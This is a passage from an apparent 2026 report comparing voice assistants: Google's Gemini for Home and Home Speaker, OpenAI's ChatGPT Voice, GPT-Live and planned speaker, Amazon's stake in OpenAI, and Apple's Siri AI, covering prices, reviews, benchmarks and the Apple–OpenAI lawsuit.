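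Google also had no new speaker to sell. It had announced the Google Home Speaker at the start of October 2025 for release the following spring (Tuohy, 2025, *Hands-on with the new Google Home Speaker coming next year*).

### A new speaker and a year of repairs

Google spent much of the spring making simple commands faster. In March, it announced that it had cut the delay for everyday smart-home commands by up to 40%, and in April that it had cut up to 1.5 seconds from commands for lights and plugs. Some of those commands must have taken more than 1.5 seconds before the change, and Amazon's engineers consider a second or two the limit for an entire response. In May, Google moved the assistant to a newer model, Gemini 3.1, and said that users could now lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a timer and start a podcast with one sentence. It also reduced how often Gemini wrongly said that it couldn't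 play music or control a lamp.

The Google Home Speaker went on sale on 25 June for $99.99, according to Kerns (2026) in *Google's new Gemini-powered smart speaker is finally available for pre-order*. Anyone who bought one before the end of September also got six months of Home Premium. It was Google's first new smart speaker in six years. By then Google seemed to have discontinued its two older speakers, the Nest Mini and Nest Audio, which left buyers with a single model. Because of this, Singh (2026), in *Google just pushed me one step closer to ditching Google Home*, considered moving to Amazon for the first time in nearly a decade.

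Reviewers generally liked the speaker more than the assistant. The Verge titled its review *Google built a great smart speaker, but Gemini isn’t ready for it*. T3's *Google Home Speaker review* praised the sound and the price but noticed a slight lag, and BGR's *Google Home Speaker Review* called the product "Solid, Dependable, And Slow". Pickr's *Google Home Speaker reviewed* describes the worst experience, in Australia, where Gemini could not play the playlist that the site uses to test every speaker and, after a long attempt, suggested unplugging the device.

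A more favorable *Google Home Speaker Review* describes using Gemini in a house with two thermostats. When the reviewer asked it to turn on the air conditioning, Gemini turned on the upstairs unit without asking which one the reviewer meant. It then correctly set both thermostats from one casual sentence that mentioned the living room and "upstairs too".

In July, Google extended Gemini Live, its free-flowing conversation mode, to first-generation devices (Morgan, 2026, *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live*). An August update improved Spotify, lighting and announcements to other rooms, but TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’* found that users were angry that Google hadn't fixed missing and broken features first. Gemini still had problems in October, when Google released a large patch that Diaz (2026) described as much-needed help in *Gemini acting funny?*.

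Gemini for Home improved in November, when Google finished speeding up its responses to common smart-home commands, according to *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026). Google also fixed a fault that made Gemini lose track of which lights it had just turned off when someone asked for them back on. In *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, Grush (2026) described problems at first but wrote on 3 December that even his older devices had improved dramatically after the late-November update. Steele (2026) found similar reactions on Reddit in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, including one from a Nest Mini owner who had expected the upgrade to be horrible but was impressed by how quickly the lights responded.

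This is weak evidence for a turnaround. Steele's article relies on forum posts, and a day later Walker (2026) noted in *Poll* that several readers still didn't regard Gemini as an upgrade. In the reader poll in Grush's article, more people planned to leave Google than to switch to Gemini, but with only 29 votes, the difference was about eight people to six. Gemini for Home also remains in early access, more than a year after it began and almost ten months after Amazon ended that phase for Alexa+ in the US.

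### What Google gives away and what it charges for

While Amazon sells unlimited Alexa+ as a single package, Google divides its assistant by feature, according to its *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Google introduced the prices in this table in October 2025.

| | No subscription | Home Premium Standard | Home Premium Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| Questions, timers, alarms, lists, calendar, music and smart-home control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
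| Follow-up requests without repeating "Hey Google" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini Live | No | Yes | Yes |
| Questions about camera footage and a daily summary of it | No | No | Yes |

The Standard price seems to have stayed the same until at least June 2026. A blog post that month, *Google Home Speaker Gemini 2025* (aarhamforensics, 2026), put the cost of the new speaker and a year's subscription at $220, which works out to $10 a month for the subscription after subtracting the speaker's price.

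A user starts a Gemini Live conversation by saying "Hey Google, let's chat" and can then pause, interrupt or change the subject without repeating the wake phrase. The free version also keeps listening for a few seconds after an answer, so a user can follow a question about the weather with "How about in Seattle?" Live is meant for longer exchanges, such as planning a dinner around what is in the fridge. Before an upgrade that Google began rolling out in late November, subscribers had to end the Live conversation to set a timer or control a lamp.

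Several reviewers object to the charge. Thurrott's *Google Home Speaker Review* criticizes Google for putting perhaps the most important feature behind a paywall, and a long-term user writing for Android Authority thinks Gemini Live should be free. Creating automations by voice also requires Home Premium, according to Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Alexa+ includes this for Prime members, and it was one of the Consumer Reports reviewer's favorite features.

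Which assistant costs less depends mainly on whether a household already has Prime, which includes Alexa+ at no extra charge. For a household without Prime, a Google Home Speaker with the free assistant costs $99.99 with no subscription, while an Echo Dot at its August price plus a year of Prime costs about $219. The Google speaker with a year of Gemini Live costs almost exactly the same as the Echo Dot with Prime, though Prime also includes delivery and films. Amazon added a limited free version of Alexa+ to Fire TV in August, but using Alexa+ on an Echo still requires Prime or the separate subscription.

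Charging for long conversations makes good financial sense for Google. These conversations need the most computing, so the people who have them help to pay for it, and Google can count how many households think a conversational speaker is worth $10 a month. Amazon gets neither benefit from its bundle. The drawback is that households that never subscribe may see little difference between Gemini and the assistant it replaced, apart from the early bugs.

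### What the comparisons measured

The published comparisons don't run a large set of identical everyday requests on both Alexa+ and Gemini and count how many work, which would be useful to anyone choosing between them. The best count for Alexa+ comes from a 135-task test by the reviewer pogueman, but he didn't give Gemini the same tasks. *Alexa+ versagt im Test* (Bergmann, 2026) identifies him as the former New York Times columnist David Pogue.

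In 2017, the advertising agency 360i put about 3,000 questions to a Google Home and an Amazon device, and Google's assistant was six times more likely to answer correctly, Fortune (2017) reported. That result is obsolete because both companies have since replaced those assistants. The test also covered only questions, which Google could use its search engine to answer, and left out tasks such as controlling lamps and setting timers. Alexa still had 70% of the market for voice-controlled speakers in March 2017, according to eMarketer.

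In *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus*, a November comparison for BGR, Roepel (2026) prefers Gemini for its price, its range of compatible devices and how well it connects with Google's other products, but she reports no test of either assistant. Part of her price argument is also weak. She cites Gemini plans from $4.99 to $99.99 a month, but those are for Google's chatbot in general, and a speaker's features depend on Home Premium. She also compares a Google Nest Hub at about $99 with an Amazon Echo Hub at about $179, although the Echo Hub is a wall-mounted control panel and Amazon's Echo Show displays are a closer match.

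Roepel is right about old hardware. Google offers Gemini for every speaker it has made, including the original Google Home from 2016, though that model doesn't support Gemini Live. Alexa+ doesn't run on the first Echo or on the first two generations of the Echo Show.

Another BGR article, *5 Things Amazon Alexa Actually Does Better Than Google Home*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about connecting devices. It gives Alexa the advantage because it has fewer compatibility problems, more capable routines and better control through its app. The two articles can disagree this much because neither is based on counts. A household with Nest cameras and thermostats will probably agree with Roepel, but one with a mixture of cheap plugs and bulbs may not.

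Alexa+ has a clearer advantage in tasks outside the home. It can book a table through OpenTable or order an Uber, though reviewers have reported errors. Google's help page, by contrast, suggests asking Gemini for a reminder to make a brunch reservation. Alexa+ was also ahead in finding films at the end of 2025, when users could describe a scene from a Prime Video movie and go straight to it. Android Authority's *Google TV with Gemini needs this new Alexa Plus feature, like, yesterday* (2025) argued that Google should copy the feature.

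Neither assistant is clearly better at music. Alexa+ played Pogue the wrong pieces because it misread his Spotify account, and Gemini couldn't find Pickr's playlist. In May, Google also had to fix Apple Music, which had stopped playing on its speakers. For lamps and timers, the most recent reports favor Gemini. Grush was pleased with it in December, and mobiFlip's reviewer switched Alexa+ off in November. But these reports come from two households with different devices, and one of them tested Alexa+ for only a week.

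### No way back to Google Assistant

People with Alexa+ can return to the original Alexa, but once a household accepts Gemini, Google doesn't let it go back. The change applies to the whole home, including any compatible speaker added later.

This matters most to people with speakers from other manufacturers. After Grush switched his home, his JBL display stayed on Google Assistant with reduced support. It still controlled his devices but failed to understand more of his other requests. His Lenovo display didn't get the upgrade either, although other owners of the model had received it, and one cheap smart plug stopped working. He advises Sonos owners to wait, because switching can stop their speakers' special commands from working.

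Google will shut down Google Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027, according to *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026). Google promises that Gemini will be available on all devices by then, but Schenck expects to hear about problems with some of the older ones.

A firm date spares Google the cost of maintaining two assistants, which Amazon still bears. But Google also loses a way to tell when customers are unhappy. Amazon can see how many people go back to the original Alexa, and has to keep Alexa+ good enough that few of them do. Google customers who dislike Gemini have to keep using it or buy another company's speaker.

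### Phones and calendars against a store

Google's main advantage is that many people already keep much of their personal information in its products. Gemini can move a workout in Google Calendar, and it is replacing Google Assistant on Android phones too, so people will soon have the same assistant at home and on their phones. It can also use Google's search engine to answer questions about the world. Supported displays now have a "Sources" button that shows which websites an answer came from, which partly addresses the kind of confidently stated error Alexa+ made about the depth of an Austrian lake.

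Gemini for Home doesn't work with the Google Workspace accounts that companies and schools use, so it's much less useful to someone who keeps all their appointments in a work calendar.

Amazon's advantages are its store, Prime and its speakers. It can turn a request for dog food into a sale, while Google has no comparable store and would have to pass the order to another company. Amazon also began with a large lead in speakers and has kept releasing new Echo models, while Google went six years without a new speaker, so Amazon very probably still has more speakers in American homes.

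These strengths lead the two companies to different priorities. Google has put much of its effort into cameras. With the Advanced plan, a person can ask whether the dog has been on the couch, and cameras can now trigger other devices when they detect a raccoon near the trash. Amazon has concentrated on partners that take bookings and payments. Google therefore needs people to subscribe and buy cameras, while Amazon needs them to shop. Both companies let kitchen timers get worse for a while, perhaps partly because they earn nothing directly from them.

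Customers don't seem especially loyal to either. In a poll in Singh's article asking which speakers readers would buy into today, Google Home beat Amazon Echo by only 33% to 31%. The sample of 111 readers is small, but the website is about Android, so Google should have won easily.

### Do both companies have the same problem?

Gizmodo found Alexa+ and Gemini for Home equally disappointing, though its writer had used only Gemini at length. Gizmodo had earlier argued that every company has trouble fitting a language model into an existing voice assistant. Tuohy attributes the trouble to the change from fixed commands to language models.

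The assistants' failures support this view, because two companies that build their systems separately are unlikely to arrive at such similar faults by chance. Alexa+ told Del Rey that Spotify was playing when it wasn't, and until November, Gemini sometimes said nothing was playing when a user asked it to stop the music. Both assistants mistook background conversation for commands. Both also talked too much, and in March Google shortened a typical confirmation from "Alright, I've created an alarm for 9 AM" to "Alarm set for 9 AM".

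But language models can't explain every problem, because Google's speakers were getting worse before most of them had Gemini. Android Authority described dozens of complaints about devices that ignored simple commands, played the wrong music or set alarms in the wrong room, and suggested that Google's preparations for the switch to Gemini might be the cause. The original Alexa had also become buggier, according to Consumer Reports. Some failures don't involve the assistant. Google says that slow responses and "offline" messages often come from faulty connections to device makers' own services, and in April it gave those companies a tool for finding the faults.

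*One Year In, Your AI Voice Assistant Still Can't Do Its Job* (Cohen, 2026), a column that appears to be machine-written, calls Alexa+ and Gemini for Home the same structural failure. It cites Consumer Reports on Alexa+ and The Verge's podcast on Gemini, whose hosts found Gemini slower than Google Assistant and often unable to control devices it should have known about. The column overstates how much these sources agree, because the Consumer Reports reviewer found bugs in Alexa+ but liked it overall.

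The November improvements are better evidence that the fault isn't permanent. Grush's speakers got faster and more dependable with the same hardware and basic approach, so the earlier trouble was at least partly due to unfinished engineering. Replacing fixed commands with a language model most likely made both assistants worse at simple jobs. Each company can probably repair most of the damage at its own pace, but both released their assistants to the public before doing so.

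Someone could test this fairly simply by giving the same commands to the original Alexa, Alexa+, Google Assistant and Gemini in the same room, with the same lamps. If the old assistants carried out 97% of the commands and the new ones 90%, about two hundred commands to each would usually be enough to show the difference. The tester would need two Google accounts, because Google switches a whole home at once, and would have to finish before August 2027, when Google Assistant stops working on speakers.

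## How does ChatGPT compete without a speaker of its own?

OpenAI had a language model but no speakers, while Amazon and Google had to fit language models into speakers that people already owned. ChatGPT Voice, the spoken mode of OpenAI's chatbot, runs on phones and computers, so it competes with Alexa+ much more for answering questions and conversation than for setting timers and controlling lamps. In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt it on new models, called GPT-Live, that can listen and talk at the same time. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI is also developing a speaker for release in 2027. Amazon would lose some customers to a successful ChatGPT speaker, but it has agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and sells it computing power.

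### An old model on a phone

When Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the US in February 2026, ChatGPT Voice was good at conversation but ran on an old model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Live*, describes it as a GPT-4o-era model whose knowledge ended sometime in 2024. Willison had mostly stopped using it to work through ideas because its answers were too weak. An earlier update had added a live transcript, maps and weather forecasts to spoken chats, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade*, but only typed chats could use the newer GPT-5.1. People therefore often got better answers by typing than by speaking.

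Even so, Del Rey had found in July 2025 that Alexa+ was no better to talk to than this older voice mode. Amazon's advantage is in the kitchen, where a cook with wet hands can call to an Echo but has to tap a button in the ChatGPT app before talking to it. A phone also usually belongs to one person, so a five-year-old can't ask it a question while the owner is out. On a walk or a train, the phone is more useful because people already have it with them.

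ChatGPT Voice could not control a home. It supported neither apps nor connectors, the two ways of linking ChatGPT to other companies' services, according to ToolNavs' *Why can't you use connectors and apps in ChatGPT Voice?*, which cites OpenAI's help pages. But owners of a Homey, a hub that controls smart-home devices from many brands, could control their lamps through typed chats after setting up a connector by hand, according to Homey's instructions.

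### Listening and speaking at once

The first version of ChatGPT Voice chained three models. One turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. Alexa+ works in broadly the same way. Each handover takes time, and a transcript loses information such as a hesitant tone. Advanced Voice Mode, which came next, handled the audio in a single model and was faster, but it still had to wait for the user to finish before answering.

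ChatGPT's old voice mode listened for silence to judge when the user had finished, but no length of silence works well. If the software waits half a second, it will interrupt anyone who stops for 0.8 seconds to remember a name. If it waits 1.5 seconds, it will let that person finish, but every reply will start at least 1.5 seconds late. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) acknowledges that the old mode could mistake a short pause or a noise for the end of a turn.

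GPT-Live has no such rule. It processes incoming sound while producing its own, which telecom engineers call full-duplex. Many times a second, it selects among speaking, continuing to listen, pausing, interrupting and calling a tool. It can also make brief sounds, such as "mhmm", to signal that it is listening without taking over the conversation.

A traveler might say, "Find me a train to New York that gets in before, hang on, before eleven thirty." An assistant that relies on silence to tell when a speaker has finished might start searching at "hang on". GPT-Live can stay quiet because the sentence is obviously unfinished. The complete request needs a web search, so GPT-Live passes it to a larger model, which was GPT-5.5 at the July launch. The two models share the conversation's context but run separately, so GPT-Live can keep talking while the larger one searches, and the traveler can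 add that the train mustn't leave before eight. When the result arrives, GPT-Live works it into what it is saying.

Handing over the hard questions also means ChatGPT Voice no longer has to rely on an old model to answer them. When OpenAI improves its main model, it can connect GPT-Live to the newer version instead of building a new voice model. It did this on 9 September, when it let ChatGPT Voice use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to release notes from OpenAI (2026).

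Neither idea was new. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an analysis in the newsletter The Batch, lists several predecessors. They include Moshi, a full-duplex model that the research lab Kyutai released in 2024, and a system from Thinking Machines Lab that paired a fast conversational model with a slower reasoning one. OpenAI brought the combination to a mass audience.

GPT-Live would face a harder test on a kitchen speaker than on a phone. Someone who taps the Voice button clearly wants to talk to ChatGPT, but a speaker on the counter hears everyone in the room, which is probably how Rotter lost his kitchen timer. OpenAI says GPT-Live is better than the old mode at focusing on the user's voice when others are talking nearby. That helps when only one person is speaking to it, but in a family, three people may all want to use the speaker and also talk to each other.

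### How much better is it?

OpenAI had people compare the new and old voice modes in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. They preferred the full version of the new mode, GPT-Live-1, to the old one 75.7% of the time, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2% of the time. OpenAI also gave the models two standard tests: GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts on the web. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports the scores below.

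| Test | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 at high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 45.3% | 84.2% |
| BrowseComp | 0.7% | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement in the table comes from the larger model in the background, and the jump in BrowseComp mainly reflects how weak the old mode was without one. High effort also means a longer wait, and OpenAI didn't publish response times with the July release. The preference figures are better evidence about the quality of conversation. But all these results compare GPT-Live only with OpenAI's older product, so they don't show whether it is better than Alexa+ or Gemini Live. Conversations of five to ten minutes are also a poor guide to how people use an assistant in the kitchen, where most requests last a few seconds.

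OpenAI gave a slightly broader comparison in September, when it opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the model scored 30 percentage points higher than the company's previous voice model for developers on Full Duplex Bench, which tests how a system handles pauses, interruptions and turn-taking. When backed by GPT-6 Astra, it also ranked first on Tau3, a set of spoken customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and phone companies. The language-teaching company Speak found that the model interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier systems. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, but a drop of that size is consistent with the model's design, since language learners pause a lot.

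There is much less independent evidence. Willison, who had early access for a few weeks, called GPT-Live very impressive and once talked to it for an hour while walking a dog. But it kept interrupting him to laugh at things he hadn't meant as jokes, including a question about where owls go before dusk. The old design could hardly have produced this fault because it waited for silence before speaking, while GPT-Live can speak at any time. Willison found the laughter rude, reported it, and noticed it less after OpenAI made changes.

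### What a conversation costs

At the July launch, free users got GPT-Live-1 mini, and Go, Plus and Pro subscribers got the full GPT-Live-1. Two months later, OpenAI moved Go subscribers to GPT-Live-1 mini and set daily limits.

| Plan | Voice model since 9 September 2026 | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| Go | GPT-Live-1 mini | 3 hours |
| Plus | GPT-Live-1 | 3 hours |
| Pro, $100 a month | GPT-Live-1 | 15 hours |
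| Pro, $200 a month | GPT-Live-1 | None |

Few people talk to an assistant for three hours a day, so Plus subscribers will rarely reach their limit. Google charges at least $10 a month for Gemini Live on a home speaker, while OpenAI offers the smaller version of its conversation mode free to anyone with a phone.

Both ChatGPT Voice and Alexa+ are expensive to offer for free. OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1 and bills separately for the model that does the harder work. The five cents a day per household in the earlier break-even example would buy one minute of GPT-Live. Twenty ten-second requests a day would use a little over three minutes and cost about $61 a year, before any harder work. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but the expense may still help explain why Amazon uses simpler programs for "Alexa, stop". A company building a cheap kitchen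 speaker on GPT-Live would probably have to charge a subscription.

Developers can connect GPT-Live to another company's model for the harder work, and they can use it on phone lines. Yelp uses it to answer restaurants' calls about reservations and food orders. If Alexa+ can't book a table because the restaurant doesn't use OpenTable, a voice agent answering the restaurant's phone could eventually offer another way to book, though someone would still have to call.

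### Can ChatGPT turn off the kitchen lights?

ChatGPT can control smart home devices in some homes through typed chats. In June 2026, Athom, the maker of Homey, released an app for ChatGPT that users can link with one click, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT just made managing your Homey smart home a whole lot easier* (2026). Homey says the app's features include checking and controlling devices, moving them to another room in the system, and creating automations from a description.

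The first users had mixed results. In *ChatGPT MCP integration fails*, a thread on Homey's user forum, one person found that ChatGPT could read the temperature but couldn't turn on a light. That person later got it to turn on a heater, but still had problems with some lights. Another got a message that Homey had temporarily disabled control commands. These reports date from the app's first days and don't show how well it works now. One user liked asking about the climate in the house, which requires only sensor readings.

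Doing the same by voice was harder. Thurrott reported that GPT-Live launched with limitations on connected apps, and OpenAI's announcement does not list controlling lamps or thermostats among the new voice mode's uses. It is unclear whether ChatGPT Voice can operate a Homey in December 2026. Dictation, a separate feature that turns speech into a typed message, should get around the limit, but the user loses the fluent conversation that GPT-Live was built for.

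A household would also need a Homey, or another system with a ChatGPT app, while an Echo owner has usually connected the lamps to Alexa already. Even if the connection worked perfectly, the user would have to find a phone to turn off a light, and a wall switch is often closer. ChatGPT can therefore take over the questions that people used to ask Alexa, but it is poorly placed to replace an Echo.

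GPT-Live also doesn't support live video yet, though it accepts photos and typed messages during a conversation, according to OpenAI's *GPT Live FAQ*. Eligible subscribers who want to use live video have to go back to Advanced Voice Mode.

### A speaker shaped like a doughnut

OpenAI's planned speaker would give ChatGPT a device of its own. In an October court filing, the company confirmed that it is developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era". The details come from Bloomberg, which cited people familiar with the project, and OpenAI could still change them.

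*OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) summarized Bloomberg's first report on the speaker, from July. The speaker has no screen, but it has a camera, other sensors and a rechargeable battery that lets people carry it from room to room. It would control smart-home devices, play music, answer questions and respond to messages, using GPT-Live for its voice. It would also use personal information such as emails to anticipate its owner's needs.

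A second report followed in August. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026), the device is metal, about the size of a hockey puck, with parts that move when it responds, and will cost between $300 and $400. OpenAI is designing it with LoveFrom, the studio of former Apple designer Jony Ive. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Ive's hardware startup, io, for $6.5 billion. Bloomberg expected OpenAI to show the speaker before the end of 2026 and sell it in 2027.

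At $300, OpenAI's speaker would cost three times as much as the Google Home Speaker and almost four times as much as an Echo Dot at its August price. Putting an Echo Dot in each of four rooms would cost about $320. OpenAI seems to expect people to carry one good speaker from room to room, but if someone has taken it upstairs, nobody in the kitchen can use it to set a timer. The high price might let OpenAI earn money on the device itself, but it also makes the company unlikely to soon reach as many homes as Amazon did with its cheap Echo speakers.

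The camera and the access to email will put off some buyers. Amazon and Google also sell home cameras and let their assistants use personal data, but OpenAI would be asking buyers to accept both at once, in a device they carry into their bedrooms.

### Apple's lawsuit

A lawsuit could delay the speaker. On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, io Products and two former Apple employees, alleging a coordinated scheme to take confidential information and speed up OpenAI's move into hardware, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. OpenAI denies this, arguing that Apple wants to stop its employees from leaving for a competitor and is presenting ordinary job interviews as theft.

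At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction against the use of its trade secrets, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was more doubtful about Apple's request to inspect every device and file store that contained its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Two weeks later, the judge ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its employees' devices and its recruiting, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

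OpenAI has made a similar accusation in return. Hours before the October hearing, it told the court that an employee who had joined from Apple and later returned there had sent more than a hundred confidential files, including pictures of unreleased hardware, to personal accounts. Apple replied that it had found no evidence for OpenAI's claims.

An injunction against using Apple's secrets would not by itself stop OpenAI from selling a speaker, but it could force changes if any part of the design or manufacturing depended on them. Apple alleges, for instance, that OpenAI misled one of Apple's manufacturing partners into using a confidential metal-finishing technique for OpenAI. If the court found that the metal speaker relied on that technique, OpenAI would have to find another finish, and such a late change could easily delay the speaker by months. Otherwise, OpenAI might lose little more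 than legal fees and its engineers' time.

### Amazon's stake in its rival

OpenAI's speaker would compete with Amazon's own, but Amazon also has a financial interest in OpenAI. On 27 February 2026, three weeks after the US release of Alexa+, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, $15 billion at first and the rest once certain conditions are met. OpenAI also expanded an existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud services by $100 billion over eight years. At the $730 billion valuation CNBC (2026) reported that day, the full investment would buy Amazon between 6% and 7% of the company.

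The added cloud spending averages $12.5 billion a year, about two and a half times what Amazon's devices business used to lose. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the spending is revenue that Amazon has to build data centers to earn. Still, they show why Amazon might accept some competition from ChatGPT in the home. If a family asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of Alexa+, Amazon avoids the cost of answering and may supply the processors that ChatGPT uses. If the family also starts shopping through ChatGPT, Amazon could lose orders and advertising, which matter far more to it.

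In the same CNBC interview, the host asked whether deals like this are circular, since an investor can get its money back as payment for services. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answered that they work only if customers bring new revenue into the industry. Jassy said that OpenAI would not use Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, unless it was worthwhile, and that the chip had a 30 to 40% advantage in price and performance.

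The agreement could also affect Alexa+ directly. A day after the US release, *Hey Alexa—Amazon may be teaming up with OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) described reported talks about using OpenAI's models in Amazon products, including Alexa. Under the final agreement, Amazon's developers can use customized OpenAI models in "customer-facing applications", alongside Amazon's own Nova models. That description covers Alexa+, but the announcement doesn't name it, and Jassy and Altman didn't mention Alexa in the interview. When Axios asked which products would come first, Amazon replied "still TBD" (*Amazon's OpenAI deal could reshape how you shop — eventually*, 2026).

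Amazon had good reason to want outside help. In June, its AI chief, Peter DeSantis, admitted that its models "haven't been at the frontier" and hoped to close the gap within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI's models have since become available on Bedrock, the Amazon service that hosts the models behind Alexa+, so engineers could add one without rebuilding the assistant. But the companies' latest joint announcement, published on 1 December (OpenAI, 2026), is about business customers and Amazon's own programmers, who use OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The 2026 agreements allow Amazon to put OpenAI models into Alexa+, but neither company has confirmed that Amazon has done so.

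A better model also may not help much with the jobs that Alexa+ gets wrong. Goldman quotes an engineer who was testing unreleased features in October 2025 and asked Alexa+ to turn off one light. It turned off the whole power strip, including an aquarium filter, and the engineer's fish died. A stronger model might have chosen the right device, but only if the rest of the system had identified the light's socket for it.

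## What became of Apple's delayed Siri?

Apple released its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, on 14 September 2026, about seven months after Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States and more than two years after Apple first promised it. Most reviewers find it far better than the old Siri on a phone, mainly because it can search the owner's emails, messages and photos. Apple's first smart display, HomeView, did not go on sale until 13 November, and early reviewers liked the hardware more than the assistant.

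### From promise to postponement

In June 2024, Apple announced that Siri would draw on the user's personal information and take actions inside apps. On 7 March 2025, nine days after Amazon announced Alexa+, Apple postponed both features. In a statement reprinted in TidBITS's *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* (2025), Apple spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy said the work would take "longer than we thought". In an article that the Wisconsin School of Business quotes, CNBC warned at the time that Apple risked falling behind Amazon and Google. But CNBC pointed out that Amazon hadn't released Alexa+ yet, and that every consumer voice assistant had trouble with wrong answers and automated tasks.

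The new Siri did not appear at Apple's developer conference in June 2025. Forrester analyst Dipanjan Chatterjee called the silence around it "deafening", Fortune (2025) reported. Apple had advertised the missing features and later settled a class-action lawsuit over them, according to Thurrott's *What If Siri … Just Worked?*.

Apple eventually got help from a competitor, Google, which confirmed a multi-year AI collaboration on 12 January 2026, according to the trade publisher Carroll. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* notes that press reports put the price at roughly $1 billion a year. When Alexa+ opened to everyone three weeks after Google's confirmation, iPhone owners still had the old Siri, which could use ChatGPT but lacked the personal features Apple had promised. Apple presented those features on 8 June, and Fortune (2026) described Siri AI as fulfilling the promise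 Apple made in 2024.

### Rockwell's explanation

Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, explained the delay to reporters in June 2026. That first year, Apple had a working version that added tool calls to the original Siri, but it fell short of what the company wanted. Apple also had a more ambitious design that required much bigger changes, and it chose that one. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* quotes Rockwell as saying that Apple "tore it to the ground, rebuilt it from the ground up".

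Amazon released Alexa+ before it was finished and fixed it while customers were using it. Apple did not release its first attempt at the new Siri, which spared iPhone owners the bugs but left them with the old Siri for longer.

Rockwell's account plausibly explains the time since 2025, but not why Apple advertised features in 2024 that it was nowhere near ready to deliver. TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* makes the related objection that a company with Apple's talent and experience could have known from the start what an AI assistant would need, especially with competitors' models to study. Rockwell also credited the new Siri's abilities to its underlying models, which Apple had built with Google, so Apple's earlier models were probably part of the problem too.

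### What Apple released, and to whom

Siri AI's main new ability is answering questions using information already on the phone. Apple (2026) gives the examples of finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Siri AI can also use whatever is on the screen. If a text about a potluck dinner is open, the user can ask what to bring, discuss it, and have Siri AI add a recipe to the Notes app. It answers general questions using the web. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them between devices, so Siri AI also competes with ChatGPT as a chatbot.

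Siri AI can search other companies' apps only if their developers have connected them to Spotlight, Apple's search system. Someone who keeps notes in an unconnected app can't ask Siri about them, much as an Alexa+ user can't book a restaurant that none of Amazon's partners covers.

Among iPhones, Siri AI runs only on the 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max, and all models from the iPhone 16 onward. It also runs on iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or newer, on the Vision Pro headset, and on recent Apple Watches with a suitable iPhone nearby. Unlike Alexa+, Siri AI runs some of its language models on the device. Apple's announcement doesn't mention a subscription.

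In June, Apple said it would release a test version (beta) of Siri AI for devices set to English. It added more languages on 26 October, according to its list of announcements. Siri AI was unavailable in China, where Apple was still dealing with regulators, and on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple first said that Apple Watch owners in the EU would get it, but ruled this out in a separate statement (Apple, 2026) because the watch depends on an iPhone that has Siri AI.

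Apple says it is looking for a way to offer Siri AI in the EU that protects its users' privacy and security. The dispute is probably also about competition. Siri AI can search an iPhone owner's messages and operate their apps in ways that ChatGPT and Alexa+ cannot, and EU law requires Apple to open parts of the iPhone's software to competitors.

### How much of Siri AI is Gemini?

Apple's announcement doesn't mention Google, and outside accounts of Google's role contradict each other. The Next Web writes that Siri AI runs on a custom Gemini model with about 1.2 trillion parameters. iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini* says that Apple's models "were built entirely independently of Gemini", but also quotes Apple describing them as "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

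*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* says that Apple distilled its models from Gemini models, meaning it trained them to imitate a stronger model's output. This explanation fits both Apple's wording and most of the reports. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* similarly describes Apple training the server models on its own data and refining them with data from Google's most advanced models. The resulting models are separate from Gemini but learned partly from its answers. iDrop News is therefore right that Siri AI isn't just Gemini under another name, but "entirely independently" goes too far.

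There are five models. Apple says which hardware it designed each one for.

| Model | Where it runs | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Apple chips |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer devices with more memory | Apple chips |
| AFM 3 Cloud | On servers | Apple chips |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | On servers | Apple chips |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | On servers | Nvidia processors |

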